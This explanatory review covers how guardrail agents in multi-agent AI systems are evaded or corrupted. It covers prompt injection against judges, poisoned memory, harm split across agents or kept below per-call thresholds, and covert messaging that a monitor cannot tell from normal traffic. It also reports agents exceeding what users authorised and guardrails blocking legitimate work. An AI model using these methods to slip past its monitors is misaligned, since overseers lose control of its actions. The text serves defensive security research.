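# Poisoned security agents and evasion of guardrails in multi-agent systems

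## Security agents, their job and the ways they fail

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by reading inputs, calling tools and acting on the results. The tools may include a web search, a file system or a bank's payment interface. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that exchange messages or share data, tools or memory. In most such systems, an orchestrator splits the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. The orchestrator can be an agent or ordinary code.

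Agents that can move money or delete files can do so wrongly, so developers add guardrails. A guardrail is any check, made by a model or by ordinary code, that can allow, change or block an input, message or action. Some guardrails are a single line of code, such as a rule that refuses every transfer above 10,000 euros. Others ask a language model to judge, for example, whether a transfer matches what the user asked for. This second kind is called a guardrail agent, or security agent. Its decision on one message or action is its verdict, typically allow, block or escalate to a person. The enforcement point is the place in the software where code carries out the verdict, and without it even a correct "block" verdict does not stop the action.

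Researchers define multi-agent systems differently. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) includes any network of two or more autonomous agents that decide independently and interact through messages or by changing a shared environment. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of such systems, includes only participants that can be addressed separately and whose outputs affect one another. It therefore excludes a planner, a critic and a verifier that all run inside one participant. The narrower definition is more useful for guardrails because a separate checker receives messages and returns verdicts that other agents act on, which gives an attacker a target.

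### Where the checks sit

Guardrails are usually placed on the inputs that agents read, on the messages between agents, or directly before a tool call. A hypothetical finance assistant illustrates all three placements.

A clerk in a company's accounts department asks the assistant to pay a supplier's invoice for 4,200 euros. The orchestrator splits the job into reading the invoice, preparing the transfer and paying. The invoice came by email from outside the company, so an input guardrail scans its text before any agent reads it. The scan finds nothing odd. An invoice agent then extracts the supplier's name, the amount, the account number and the due date, and sends them to the orchestrator. A message guardrail confirms that the message comes from the invoice agent and contains only what an invoice reading should.

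Next the orchestrator drafts a transfer request, which goes to the payment guardrail, a guardrail agent. The guardrail compares the request with the clerk's original instruction, the supplier's entry in the company's records and its own notes on earlier cases. The supplier matches, the account is the one on file and the amount is in line with past invoices, so the verdict is "allow". The payment agent, the only agent with access to the bank account, then calls the bank's payment tool. The code around that tool is the enforcement point. It releases a transfer only when the call comes with an "allow" verdict for that same transfer. The money leaves the account and the system logs each step. If the account number had differed from the one on file, the payment guardrail would have escalated the request to the clerk, and no money would have moved until the clerk answered.

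Deployed products have much the same layout. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode of its coding agent, Claude Code, in which model-based classifiers handle the approvals that a user would otherwise give. A probe scans what tools return (files, web pages, command output) and attaches a warning when the content looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. Before a tool call, a classifier decides whether the action may run, although read-only tools and edits inside the project folder skip this step.

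The checks between agents run at both ends of a handoff. When an agent delegates work to a subagent, a classifier can refuse the delegation. The check happens at this point because the orchestrator's instruction replaces the user's message inside the subagent, so any task looks fully authorised there. When the results come back, a second check reviews the subagent's action history, because the subagent may have read something hostile while working. This second check can only add a warning.

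### Prompt injection and poisoning

Two kinds of attack recur in the literature on these systems. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that a model reads as data but may follow as commands. It works because a language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and outside material as one stream of text, with no reliable marker of which parts carry authority. In the finance assistant, the invoice is the obvious entry point because it comes from outside the company and at least one agent has to read all of it.

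Poisoning means corrupting what a system learns from or remembers, so that its later behaviour changes. The target may be a model's training data or the stored notes an agent consults while it works. For example, if a false note in the payment guardrail's record of earlier cases links an unfamiliar account to a known supplier, the guardrail may later allow a transfer it would otherwise have stopped. Unlike an injection, which acts while the hostile text is in the model's context, poisoning can persist after the document that caused it is gone. The two can combine when an agent writes injected text into its memory.

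An attacker's options depend on their position relative to the system. Yang and colleagues distinguish four positions: outside the system, controlling only content or services that it uses; at the user's interface; inside the system, controlling one or more participating agents; and in the infrastructure, controlling shared parts such as the coordinator, the memory store or the defences themselves. For example, the sender of a doctored invoice is outside the system, while someone who can edit the payment guardrail's settings is in the infrastructure.

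### Evasion and corruption

Evasion means getting a harmful action past a guardrail without altering the guardrail itself. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, illustrates this with stray road markings that mislead a driverless car and could send it into oncoming traffic, even though nobody has changed the car's software. Similarly, a fraudulent transfer may pass the payment guardrail because the amount is ordinary, the supplier's name is right and the guardrail has no information that would expose the fraud.

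Corruption means that a guardrail has been changed or misled. The effect may be lasting, as with poisoned memory or altered settings, or limited to a single verdict, as when the text under inspection contains an injection aimed at the guardrail. The boundary between corruption and evasion is not always clear. A transfer request with a plausible but false justification could reasonably be classed as evasion, because an intact guardrail missed a harmful item, or as attempted corruption, because the justification was meant to mislead the guardrail.

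The distinction still matters for repair. After an evasion, operators need to give the guardrail better evidence or better rules, but they have no special reason to doubt its other verdicts. After a lasting corruption, they need to restore the guardrail to a trustworthy state and recheck every verdict it has given since the corruption began. An operator who mistakes corruption for evasion may add rules to a guardrail whose memory still contains the attacker's notes.

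### Harm allowed and work refused

Security engineers also sort failures by the security property they violate. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, sorts attackers' goals this way. According to the OECD's summary, these goals are to violate availability, integrity or privacy. In a presentation on the subject, Vassilev defines an integrity violation as causing incorrect model output, and an availability breakdown as disrupting timely and reliable access to the model.

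These definitions need a small adjustment for guardrails, because a wrongful block is also an incorrect output. It is clearer to sort guardrail failures by consequence, so that allowing harm is an integrity failure and refusing legitimate work is an availability failure. Both can happen to an intact guardrail and to a corrupted one. An intact payment guardrail might miss a fraud, or block a genuine invoice that someone has made look suspicious. A poisoned one might approve a payment to a thief's account, or reject an honest supplier every month until the supplier stops delivering.

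Reducing one of these two failures tends to increase the other, and Anthropic has measured this trade-off in auto mode. Its action classifier works in two stages, a fast filter that errs towards blocking and a slower review of whatever the filter flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of benign actions, and adding the review cut that to 0.4%. But the review also let through more actions that should have been blocked. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%, or about nine cases. These are the company's own measurements, the second sample is small, and its cases involve an overeager agent with no attacker present, so the figures are better evidence of the trade-off than of the level of risk.

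Availability failures add up in an automated system. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode stops the model and turns to a person. If no person is available, it ends the process, so a short run of wrong verdicts can end an unattended job. Researchers have studied availability failures much less. Yang and colleagues found only one study with direct evidence for attacks on shared resources and control components, in which blocking behaviour spread from agent to agent.

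### Why attackers aim at the checker

The first reason to attack a checker is that others rely on its verdict. The payment agent acts because the payment guardrail returned "allow", without investigating the invoice again. People rely on such verdicts too. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic started new sessions on several of its subscription plans in auto mode from 14 August 2026, and announced the same default for most of its Claude apps in an October update. Users had been approving 97% of the permission prompts they saw.

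The company also paid 1,053 testers to work through a coding session in which one prompt asked them to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. This is again a company's study of its own product in a test environment, but the gap is large enough to make handing over approvals look sensible for routine work. Doing so also concentrates the risk, because a flaw in the classifier is present in every session that depends on it, whereas inattentive people make scattered mistakes. Anthropic says that auto mode does not eliminate risk and still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

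Security agents are also attractive targets because they are exposed to attackers. A guardrail that screens documents for attacks has to read the attacks, so an outsider with no other access to the system can often still get text to it. Builders can reduce this exposure by limiting what the guardrail reads, though this leaves it with less evidence. Anthropic withholds tool outputs from auto mode's action classifier because hostile content enters through them. It also removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action.

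Guardrails also tend to hold privileges. A checker may need to read other agents' messages, open confidential records and stop or release actions. Whoever controls the checker gains all these privileges, unless its builders apply least privilege, giving each component only the access its task requires. Yang and colleagues note more generally that wider visibility helps an overseer detect attacks and trace their source, but may concentrate sensitive information and control in the overseer.

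### Overseer attacks and unsafe combinations

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues give this threat its own category in their 2025 taxonomy, revised in April 2026. They call it "overseer attacks" in the text and "oversight attacks" in the overview table. The category covers agents that know about the security measures around them and try to undermine those measures by stealth, by going around the overseer or by attacking it. Several agents can do this together by colluding or by dividing a task so that no single part looks wrong. The researchers add that models may discover and exploit weaknesses in oversight without any hostile aim. They conclude that designers should assume worst-case attacks against the safeguarding agents as well as against the systems that users see.

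The entry is short and relies on other people's work, so it identifies a threat without measuring it. It also focuses on misbehaving agents inside the system, but an outsider can attack without such an agent by submitting a doctored invoice that a guardrail reads.

The category rests on a broader claim by the same group: "Individually safe agents can compose into unsafe systems." They call security non-compositional, meaning that testing every part separately does not establish that the whole is safe. The finance assistant shows how this might happen. The invoice agent accurately extracts the document's contents, and the orchestrator accurately turns them into a transfer request. The payment guardrail receives a well-formed request from a trusted agent and approves it, and the payment agent carries out the transfer. Each has done its job, yet the attacker's account number has travelled from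 an outside document to the bank. Yang and colleagues trace the same route in published work on control-flow hijacking, where outside content passes through trusted agents to one with powerful tools. To see the violation clearly, someone has to follow the origin of the data and the authority behind it across the whole run.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite a result from Jones and colleagues (2024), who split the task of producing vulnerable code between two models. Either model alone succeeded in under 3% of attempts, and the pair succeeded in 43%. But one of the two was a weaker model with its safeguards removed, so this is not a clear example of two safe agents combining badly. Yang and colleagues are more cautious about the field as a whole. Among the evaluations they audited, 21 studied a failure that a single agent could also show, and only six of those ran the single-agent comparison.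 The mechanism is plausible and researchers have demonstrated cases of it, but many reported multi-agent failures might also have occurred with one agent.

### Five questions for any defence

The question "does this guardrail work?" is too vague if a safe part does not guarantee a safe whole. Yang and colleagues replace it with five questions that together describe what a defence claims to do and under what conditions. For the payment guardrail, the answers might be as follows.

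| Question | Answer for the payment guardrail |
|---|---|
| Which attack path does it target? | Outside content that leads to an unauthorised transfer |
| What does it observe? | The transfer request, the clerk's instruction, the supplier's record and its own case notes |
| When can it intervene, and how? | Before the payment tool runs, by blocking or escalating |
| What must it trust? | The supplier's record, its case notes, its own settings and the code that enforces its verdict |
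| What recovery remains if it fails? | Recalling the payment if the bank still can, and removing false entries from records and notes |

The answers expose weaknesses that a success rate would not show. If an attacker can change the supplier's record, the payment guardrail will compare a fraudulent account number with a fraudulent entry, find that they match and allow the transfer. Its reasoning may be sound, but it has to rely on a record that the attacker has changed. A second tool, perhaps one for refunds, might also be able to send money out without going through this check. Yang and colleagues warn that blocking one step does not prevent a harm while another route to it stays open.

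They also caution that stopping an attack from spreading is not the same as recovering from it. Freezing the payment agent prevents the next bad transfer, but it leaves the false supplier entry in the records and the "allow" verdict in the guardrail's case notes, where the verdict can support another approval later. Recovery means finding everything that resulted from the original compromise, withdrawing any authority that came with it, repairing the stored data and then checking that the protection works again. In the work that Yang and colleagues reviewed, researchers tested recovery less directly than prevention and containment.

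## What a guardrail agent can see and what escapes it

The payment guardrail in the finance assistant judges each transfer from only part of the run, and however good its judgement, it cannot react to anything outside that part. This limit alone creates several ways to evade a guardrail, which are easier to understand once we specify what a guardrail receives and returns.

### Events, history and verdict

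One can write down a multi-agent run as a sequence of events. Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, describe the event at step *t* as

*e*ₜ = (*τ*ₜ, *s*ₜ, *r*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *c*ₜ)

where *τ* is the type of event, *s* the sender, *r* the receiver, *x* the content and *c* whatever context the guardrail can observe. The types include user inputs, tool calls, tool results, messages between agents and handoffs. When the orchestrator in the finance assistant asks the payment agent to pay an invoice, the type is a message between agents, the content is the amount and the account number, and the context might include the clerk's original instruction.

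Writing *h*ₜ for all the events before step *t*, the guardrail is a function:

*G*(*e*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *C*, *Π*) → (*y*ₜ, *m*ₜ)

Here *C* is a set of role descriptions, one for each kind of agent, and *Π* is the rest of the application's policy. The output *y* records whether the event breaks the policy, and *m* is one of MAS-Guard's four verdicts. "Allow" and "block" have their usual meaning, "confirm" escalates the event to the user, and "reflect" sends the agent feedback so it can correct itself. If checks return different verdicts for the same event, MAS-Guard applies the most restrictive one.

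A guardrail agent's verdict depends only on the recorded events and the policy it applies. If a harmful run and a harmless run produce the same recorded events under the same policy, the guardrail returns the same verdict for both. If its model has some randomness, the verdicts may differ, but the probability of each verdict is the same for both runs.

### MAS-Guard and its results

Oracle AI's MAS-Guard has two layers. The local layer works inside individual agents, using a language model to check user input and tool outputs for prompt injection and to check whether a proposed tool call matches what the user wanted. The system layer works on the traffic between agents. Ordinary code checks the route, the message format and the declared capabilities, and a model checks whether the content suits the sender's and receiver's roles, which the application's owner defines in documents called Agent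 Charters.

The threat model allows an attacker to control user inputs, outside content, tool outputs, messages and even some of the agents. It assumes that the software connecting the agents and the owner who writes the charters are trustworthy, so it doesn't cover an attacker who can edit the payment guardrail's settings.

Kachuee and colleagues look for the lowest attack success rate that keeps utility, the score on benign tasks, at or above the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the same system without a guardrail. They tested MAS-Guard on six benchmarks, four multi-agent and two single-agent, and repeated the tests with three different models as the agents.

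| Model doing the work | Attack success, unguarded | Attack success, MAS-Guard | Utility, unguarded | Utility, MAS-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.1% | 4.8% | 50.0% | 48.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 30.6% | 4.2% | 50.7% | 50.2% |
| Grok-4.3 | 30.9% | 8.8% | 59.0% | 58.4% |

MAS-Guard met the criterion with all three models, and none of the eight other defences compared reached a lower overall attack success rate. These are good results, but the overall averages overstate the improvement on multi-agent benchmarks. They weight each benchmark by its number of test cases, and the two single-agent benchmarks are large. With GPT-5.6-Terra, those two account for about four-fifths of the improvement. On the four multi-agent benchmarks alone, the published figures imply that the attack success rate fell from roughly 14% to 5%.

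The utility criterion is also rather lenient, because a small benign sample gives a wide interval, which makes the test easier to pass. ACIArena, one of the multi-agent benchmarks, has only 99 benign cases, so a guardrail could lower the system's utility there by almost nine points and still meet the criterion.

The researchers then switched the layers on and off, which reveals more about what each one can detect. With GPT-5.6-Terra, the local layer alone reduced overall attack success to 7.8%. But on ACIArena, where hostile instructions pass from agent to agent, it only reduced attack success from 24.0% to 23.8%. Adding the model-based charter checks lowered it to 12.0%. The checks in ordinary code did little by themselves because most of the attacks used permitted routes and valid formats.

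One case from an education benchmark shows why the charters helped. An attacker posing as a director widened a task about one student's quiz into a request for every student's records. The local layer allowed the request, since reading student records was an available operation. The charter check blocked it because the agent had no authority to use the operation that way.

That kind of success depends on someone writing the right policy. Kachuee and colleagues used a coding agent to draft the charters from each benchmark's documentation and a set of development examples kept separate from the test cases. For AgentLeak, a privacy benchmark, they generated a policy for each case from its list of permitted and forbidden data. A company deploying such a system would have to work out those permissions itself.

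### Instrumentable and opaque agents

How much of an agent's work a guardrail can see depends on who runs the agent. Kachuee and colleagues call an agent instrumentable if its software lets a guardrail observe and stop steps before they take effect. Agents built with the OpenAI Agents SDK or Google's Agent Development Kit qualify because both toolkits let developers run their own code before those steps take effect. The guardrail does not need access to the model's weights or hidden reasoning. An opaque agent exposes only its messages. A typical example is another company's agent reached through the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between agents from different vendors.

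Suppose the company in the finance example replaces its own invoice agent with an outside service. A guardrail could inspect the invoice as the company's own agent loaded it, every tool call, and the extracted details. With the outside service, it can inspect only the document sent and the four fields returned. If hidden text in the invoice causes the service to return a different account number, the reply still looks normal. The payment guardrail can catch the change by comparing the number with the one on file, but it cannot determine how the service produced that number.

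Other effects may never reach the boundary. For example, the service might have sent a copy of the invoice elsewhere or saved a hostile instruction in its own memory. Kachuee and colleagues acknowledge that injections, corrupted memory and hidden tool use inside an opaque agent may go undetected, and that checking the agent's messages cannot undo what has already happened.

### Why single-call checks cannot enforce a total

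Even if a guardrail can inspect every agent, it can miss harm when it checks only one event at a time. Suppose the company allows the finance assistant to pay out at most 20,000 euros a day, but the payment guardrail checks each request with no record of the others. If it allows one payment of 4,000 euros, it will allow an identical request again because its input is the same. It would therefore approve six such payments in a day, for a total of 24,000 euros, which is over the limit.

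The same argument works for any amount. If the daily limit is *L* and the guardrail allows requests of size *a*, then ⌊*L*/*a*⌋ + 1 of them exceed the limit (the brackets mean rounding down). So a guardrail without memory must either refuse every payment or eventually let the total exceed the limit. A lower ceiling on single transfers only raises the number of invoices an attacker needs. Capping the number of requests would help, but enforcing the cap requires a record of past requests.

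The guardrail can enforce the daily limit *L* by storing *S*, the total amount already released that day. It allows a payment *a* only if *S* + *a* ≤ *L*, and then adds *a* to *S*. The first five payments bring *S* to the limit of 20,000 euros, so the guardrail blocks the sixth. *S* has to include money that leaves by any route, including refunds. Two payment agents with separate counters could release 40,000 euros between them, and two simultaneous requests could both pass if the guardrail checks both against the old total before updating it.

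Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe per-call monitoring as insufficient "by construction" against harm built from steps that each stay below a defence's threshold. Access to history helps only if the implementation keeps the relevant part of it. MAS-Guard's definition includes all earlier events, but its three local checks use at most the latest 16 messages. Its tool-call check also omits the dedicated field for the call's arguments. The check assesses whether the user wanted this kind of action, not whether the arguments are correct, the destination is authorised or the call follows the company's business rules. If the user wanted a transfer, it could therefore approve one to the wrong account, or the sixth of the day.

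### Harm split among agents or delayed

A running total works because the designers know what to add up, but harm divided among agents is often harder to express as a sum. Yang and colleagues describe attacks in which each input is acceptable and the harmful meaning appears only when another agent combines them. They single out a study of prompt fragments because it tested the fragments both separately and together, which was necessary to show that the combination caused the harm. Another study in their survey found that individually truthful reports could lead a group of agents to a false conclusion, so a fact-checker examining each report would have found no errors.

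Confidential information can leak in the same way. One finance agent might tell a supplier which invoices are overdue while another mentions the company's cash balance. Each answer could be allowed on its own, but together they may show that the company is running out of money. Agents also pass on summaries and plans instead of the original data, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that these can still reveal something the recipient had no permission to read. A filter that searches for the original confidential text will miss these leaks.

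Shared memory can delay the effect of an attack until a later session. On Monday, an agent reads a doctored email and saves a note that a supplier is changing banks. On Thursday, another agent reads the note and prepares a transfer to the new account. A guardrail that reviews one session at a time finds little wrong with either, because the email and the payment are in different sessions. It could connect them only if the system had recorded the note as an event, with its origin, and kept that record until Thursday.

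If agents act on events instead of taking turns, there may be no conversation to inspect when a stored instruction takes effect. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues therefore want monitoring to cover an agent's triggers and changes to its internal state as well as its messages. They also warn that some long-running attacks may look benign over any finite observation window.

### Channels without a check

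A guardrail may miss a channel simply because nobody connected it. For example, MAS-Guard's event interface can represent a write to a database that agents later search, but the version Kachuee and colleagues tested has no local check for that event. The false note about the supplier's bank could enter such a database without any of the three checks examining the write.

The measurements have similar gaps. AgentLeak defines seven channels through which private data can leak. The MAS-Guard tests covered four of them: the final answer, messages between agents, tool inputs and tool outputs. They left out shared memory, logs and the files that agents produce. With GPT-5.6-Terra, MAS-Guard reduced the share of attacks that leaked data from 23.1% to 5.0%, but neither figure would include a leak through a log file.

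### Checking messages, agents or whole runs

Builders can let a guardrail see one message, one agent's history, or the whole run. The table compares these options for a run of 100 events divided evenly among four agents. The computation column gives the total number of event reads if every check rereads all the available history.

| What each check covers | What it can detect | Delay | Computation | Privacy |
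|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message | Injected instructions, forbidden recipients, invalid formats | A short pause at each event | 100 readings | The checker needs only the current message |
| One agent's history | Departures from a role, repeated small steps by that agent | A pause that grows with the agent's history | 1,300 readings | The checker holds everything one agent handled |
| The whole run | Totals across agents, the route data took, harm split among agents | The longest pause, or a review after actions have taken effect | 5,050 readings | The checker holds everything that all the agents handled |

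Reusing earlier computation or summarising old events would lower these counts. A window of the latest 16 events from the whole run would need only 1,480 readings, but the guardrail would lose everything older, including the payments needed to calculate a daily total.

Privacy concerns can lead builders to give a central monitor less detail. Yang and colleagues note that a local monitor may have a full history of its neighbours while a global one works from coarser logs or metadata. Those records might show that the invoice agent contacted the payment agent nine times, but not that the account number changed between the third message and the fourth. A local monitor with the full history could catch that change.

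Slow checks can weaken security as well as cause inconvenience. MAS-Guard reduces delay by running its local checks in parallel and skipping the third for tool calls that the developer has marked as read-only. In the experiments, each event also had a 45-second deadline. If the checks have not finished by then, the system cancels them, records a timeout and lets the event pass. For a payment guardrail, it would be safer to hold the transfer instead, but an overloaded guardrail would then stop the company paying anyone. Kachuee and colleagues do not report the delay per check, so it is hard to judge how often a busy system would reach the deadline.

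A guard that sees more steps does not necessarily judge better. The comparison included two versions of AgentDoG, another group's guard model. AgentDoG judges an agent's trajectory, which is the sequence of steps leading up to a tool call or response. With GPT-5.6-Terra, the first version cut attack success from 27.1% to 13.0%, but utility fell from 50.0% to 25.5%. The newer version reduced utility less, to 37.7%, but attack success was higher, at 19.1%. In one ordinary case, the first version blocked a web search for the Zodiac killer's name as unsafe, and the agent returned no answer. In another, the newer version blocked a message containing the results of an authorised database query. The email still went out, but it said the data were unavailable.

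Differences in the models, input limits and charters may also explain part of this result. Both versions of AgentDoG use models of about 4 billion parameters and received at most 15,360 tokens (word fragments) of input, whereas MAS-Guard had a 26-billion-parameter model and charters written for most of the benchmarks. A stronger model with the same policy might do much better with a whole trajectory. Still, the experiment shows that a wide view can come with many wrongful blocks, so a team choosing a guardrail should measure them.

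### When seeing every message is not enough

In principle, recording more and connecting the records would remedy all the blind spots described so far. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that this remedy has a limit. Agents can hide information in ordinary-looking messages, and some methods make these messages statistically indistinguishable from normal traffic. A guardrail could then read every message and still be unable to tell which agents were coordinating.

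Let *P* be the probability distribution of transcripts when the agents work honestly, and *Q* the distribution when some of them secretly coordinate. A guardrail that flags a set *A* of transcripts catches a share *Q*(*A*) of the covert runs and wrongly flags a share *P*(*A*) of the honest ones. The gap between those shares can be no larger than the total variation distance between *P* and *Q*, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. If the distributions are identical, the gap is zero for every guardrail, so one that catches half of the covert runs must also flag half of the honest ones.

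It is much less certain how often this applies to real agents. The perfectly hidden methods originally required agents to share a secret key beforehand, although later constructions let them agree on one covertly. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also cite experiments in which language models passed hidden messages past equally capable overseers, but this doesn't show that no overseer could detect them. They leave a formal treatment of undetectable threats in general to later work. The proof covers only what is in the transcript. If the secret coordination ends in an unusual payment, that payment is an event a guardrail can still stop.

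One response is to reword every message to try to destroy any hidden content. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report a test of this on ChatDev, a system of agents that develop software together. Without rewording, the agents fully succeeded in 15 of 50 attempts at making small games. That fell to four with simple paraphrasing and three with paraphrasing that took account of context. Some hidden channels still survived. The sample is small and covers one system, but the loss of useful work is severe.

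A more promising response is to limit what the agents can do, whether or not anyone detects a problem. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues propose restricting permissions, resources, shared state and the protocols through which agents interact, to bound the worst possible harm. In the finance example, ordinary code could restrict the payment agent to approved suppliers and to a total of 20,000 euros a day. Even if the agents secretly colluded, they could not exceed that total or pay an account outside the list. The limit has to apply to the total because a limit of 20,000 euros per supplier, with 50 suppliers, would allow the company to lose a million euros in a day.

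Detection is still necessary with such limits. A thief who stayed within the daily limit could take 200,000 euros over ten working days, so noticing the theft on the second day would save most of the money. Volume limits are also little use for protecting secrets, because a single short message can contain a bank password. It is better to keep the password away from any agent that does not need it. Every limit also blocks some legitimate work. If genuine invoices come to 25,000 euros one day, some suppliers have to wait or a person has to approve the excess.

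## Guardrail models misled by the text they inspect

A guardrail can have all the evidence it needs and still return the wrong verdict, because the text it inspects can also affect how it judges. For example, a doctored invoice might contain a sentence meant for any model that reads it. If the payment guardrail reads that sentence, its verdict could change.

### From text to verdict

Software first assembles a prompt from the policy, the content under inspection and any context. For the payment guardrail, the policy might require every transfer to have a genuine invoice and go to the account on file. The content is the transfer request, including the orchestrator's explanation of it. The context is the clerk's instruction and the supplier's record. The prompt ends with a question, such as whether the request breaks the policy.

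The model reads all of this as one sequence of tokens and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Only "yes" and "no" matter here, and the guardrail can combine their probabilities into a score:

*s* = *P*(yes) / (*P*(yes) + *P*(no))

Ordinary code then compares *s* with a threshold *τ* and blocks the request if *s* ≥ *τ*. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.54 and "no" 0.06, with the rest spread over other words. The score is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.06) = 0.9, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 blocks the transfer.

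Other guardrails return a label without a score. In MAS-Guard, as Kachuee and colleagues describe it, each local check receives a fixed instruction and a selected part of the event. The check returns "allow" or "block" with a short reason, in JSON. If no local check applies to an event, the local layer allows it.

Guardrails also differ in what happens after they block something. *RAISED* (2026), a study of training agents to resist prompt injection, includes a comparison with Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta with 86 million parameters. The classifier scores every new tool response for safety, and if the score is below 0.5, the software replaces the whole response with a notice before the agent sees it. This requires an extra model call for each response. A false alarm also removes useful information. If the response contained an invoice, for example, the agent would lose the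 amount and due date along with the suspicious sentence.

The same threshold of 0.5 can produce very different error rates in different guard models. In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, Kanwat (2026) ran several of these models on harmful and harmless items with no attack present. At that threshold, ShieldGemma 2B missed 72.0% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the harmless ones. Qwen3Guard 0.6B missed only 10.7% but wrongly flagged 27.8%, partly because Kanwat used its strict mode, which counts "controversial" content as unsafe. Builders therefore need to choose a threshold by testing on their own traffic.

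### How hostile content reaches the judge

Since the policy and the inspected content share one prompt, every word of the content can affect *P*(yes) and *P*(no). The shift an attacker needs is easiest to see in log-odds, ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)). A score of 0.9 has log-odds of about 2.2, and the threshold of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so an attacker whose transfer would score 0.9 must add text that lowers the log-odds by more than 2.2. If the company lowers the threshold to 0.1, the necessary shift doubles to about 4.4. That makes the attack harder, but the guardrail will also block every legitimate transfer that scores between 0.1 and 0.5.

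The added text might give the judge an instruction or describe the situation falsely, for example by claiming that the supplier has just changed banks. Kanwat found that hostile content could also lead a guard to assess a harmless passage instead of the harmful request. For each of five guards tested, at least one type of attack made the guard approve over 93% of the harmful items it otherwise caught.

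The guardrail is supposed to catch the agent's mistakes, but the same hostile sentence can mislead both. The invoice agent reads the sentence first, and if it includes the sentence in its messages, the guardrail reads it too.

### Why a more capable judge may still fail

A stronger guardrail model probably recognises harmful content better on average, but resisting instructions hidden in that content is a separate ability. A model that can apply a subtle policy to an unfamiliar case may also be better at understanding and following a subtle instruction in an invoice it is inspecting.

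When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that auto mode's classifier had let through, it found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. A model that was better at spotting destructive commands would have made the same mistake.

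More reasoning doesn't necessarily help either. Auto mode uses a fast filter followed by a slower review that reasons before it decides. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out of the system, the review raised the share missed from 1.8% to 5.7%. Some increase was likely by design, because the review can release actions that the filter stopped but cannot stop any that it passed. Still, the model approved harmful actions after reasoning about them, even though the filter had caught them.

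A more elaborate arrangement of models can also do worse. *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) had one model argue that a prompt was benign, another argue that it was an injection, and a third decide. This raised fewer false alarms than asking a single model directly, but was generally worse at detecting injections. Larger models were not reliably better in Kanwat's tests either. The largest of the five guards, gpt-oss-safeguard, has 20 billion parameters and reasons about a written policy, yet without any attack it missed 43.5% of harmful items. Llama Guard 3, with 1 billion parameters, missed 37.7%. The gap could be chance, because the larger model was tested on only 200 harmful items, compared with 600 for the smaller one.

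### Evidence from tests and red teams

The broadest measurements come from research on "LLM-as-a-judge", the use of language models to grade text or code. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) introduced RobustJudge, a program that automatically tests such judges under attack. According to the review *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the tests covered 15 attack methods, seven defences and 12 models, including reasoning models. The judges were vulnerable across model families and task types, and simple attacks worked surprisingly well. Changing the prompt template alone could shift robustness by up to 40 percentage points.

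No defence in those tests was best on all three of robustness, ordinary performance and cost. The researchers also tested Alibaba's commercial product PAI-Judge. Its internal defences stopped conventional attacks, but a combination of two techniques raised its average subscores from about 1.5 to over 6.0.

*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) reported success rates of up to 73.8% for prompt injection against popular model judges. With 50 prompts per condition, sampling error alone is about 13 percentage points either way. The study recommends asking judges to compare two answers instead of scoring one, but in RobustJudge's tests, judges were susceptible under both methods. All these judges were grading content, so the rates do not transfer directly to a guardrail that approves payments, but they do show that the weakness is common among models used as judges.

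*Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, a 2026 account from the vendor NVIDIA, is closer to deployed agents. It draws on six months of assessments by the company's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. The agents ranged from coding tools to always-on assistants. The safeguard the team saw most often was a prompt telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model judging inputs or outputs. Three kinds of attack reliably defeated these controls: making a harmful request look legitimate, escalating gradually over several exchanges, and hiding harm in the side effects of routine work. The team calls defences that depend on the model "routinely subverted".

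A guardrail model has trouble screening routine work because it has to allow most of it. A coding agent needs to run tests and install software packages, so the guardrail tends to approve those commands, even though an attacker who controls the commands' inputs may be able to run any code. A payment guardrail has a similar problem because the finance assistant's job is to pay invoices.

NVIDIA's team bases its account on its own engagements and gives no controlled success rate. It does not report how many systems had a model judge, how many attempts failed or how often the judge, rather than the agent's own instructions, was at fault. The account is therefore good evidence that skilled attackers can subvert judges in real systems, but not of how often they succeed. The team mainly advises enforcing controls outside the model, and its remedies include NVIDIA's own sandbox software. It still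 recommends recent frontier models as judges because they can be harder to manipulate, but puts this last in a list ordered roughly by importance.

Other tests suggest that automated review can reduce risk considerably. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each against coding agents. According to Anthropic, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the Auto-review mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. No attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average without it, so the experiment could show little about what auto mode contributed. The attacks were designed to target an older Claude model, so the tests don't show how either product would fare against an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it.

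### Showing the judge less

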